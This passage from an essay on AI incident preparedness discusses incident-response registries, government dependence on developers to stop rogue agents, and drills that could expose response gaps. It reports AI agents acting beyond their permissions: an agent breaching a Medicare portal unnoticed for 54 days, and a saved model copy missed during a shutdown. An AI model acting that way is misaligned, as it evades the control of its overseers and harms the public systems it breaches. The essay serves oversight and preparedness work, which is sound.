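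Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist. Vague plans leave them free to negotiate later, and each company pays for its own preparation while others share the benefits. He suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing resources, and making organisations forfeit a bond if they don't act when their own trigger is met. But the risk of losing a bond gives a company a reason to set its trigger so high that it is never met. An independent panel could counter this by setting minimum triggers, but then the registry becomes a form of regulation, and Mengesha's hope that transparency might be enough looks less realistic.

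None of these proposals would by itself give a government the power to shut down an agent on a company's computers. OpenAI stopped its own agents, and Hugging Face cut off their access to its network. In the Medicare case, the government could take its own portal offline, but it had to ask OpenAI what the agent had done. Officials in the tabletop exercises had identified the same dependence on companies. The incidents confirm this dependence, at least when the developer is willing to cooperate, but they provide no evidence about developers that aren't.

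### Would rehearsal have helped?

The incidents reveal gaps, but they can't be used to judge whether rehearsal helps. A company that hosts datasets, an AI developer and a government payments agency are too different to compare fairly, and they faced different problems. The speed of a response also doesn't establish whether an institution had rehearsed.

It is still possible to ask how someone could have found each gap beforehand:

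| Gap | A way to find it |
|---|---|
| On-call staff let a suspicious run continue | Show them a similar alert and make them decide within ten minutes |
| Commercial models refused to analyse the attack | Send them a realistic attack log |
| Staff read urgent warnings once a day | Send a test message on a Friday evening |
| Nobody had contacted the AI Safety Institute | Discuss an AI intrusion with everyone who might need to know |
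| OpenAI missed a saved version of the model | Order a complete shutdown and check every copy |
| Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for 54 days | Have a test agent break into a copy of the portal and see who notices |

Only the discussion about whom to contact is a conventional tabletop exercise. The other checks require people to use real systems or make a decision under time pressure, and most would take less than a day. This supports doing more drills, although the right test is easy to design once the weakness is known. Institutions planning drills in May 2026 would have had a much longer list of possible failures to choose from.

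After the next incident, independent investigators could help determine whether rehearsal improves the response. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. They could also ask the responders what they had practised, when, and whether that practice shaped anything they did during the incident. With comparable answers from 20 or 30 incidents, researchers could begin to see whether institutions that rehearse respond faster.
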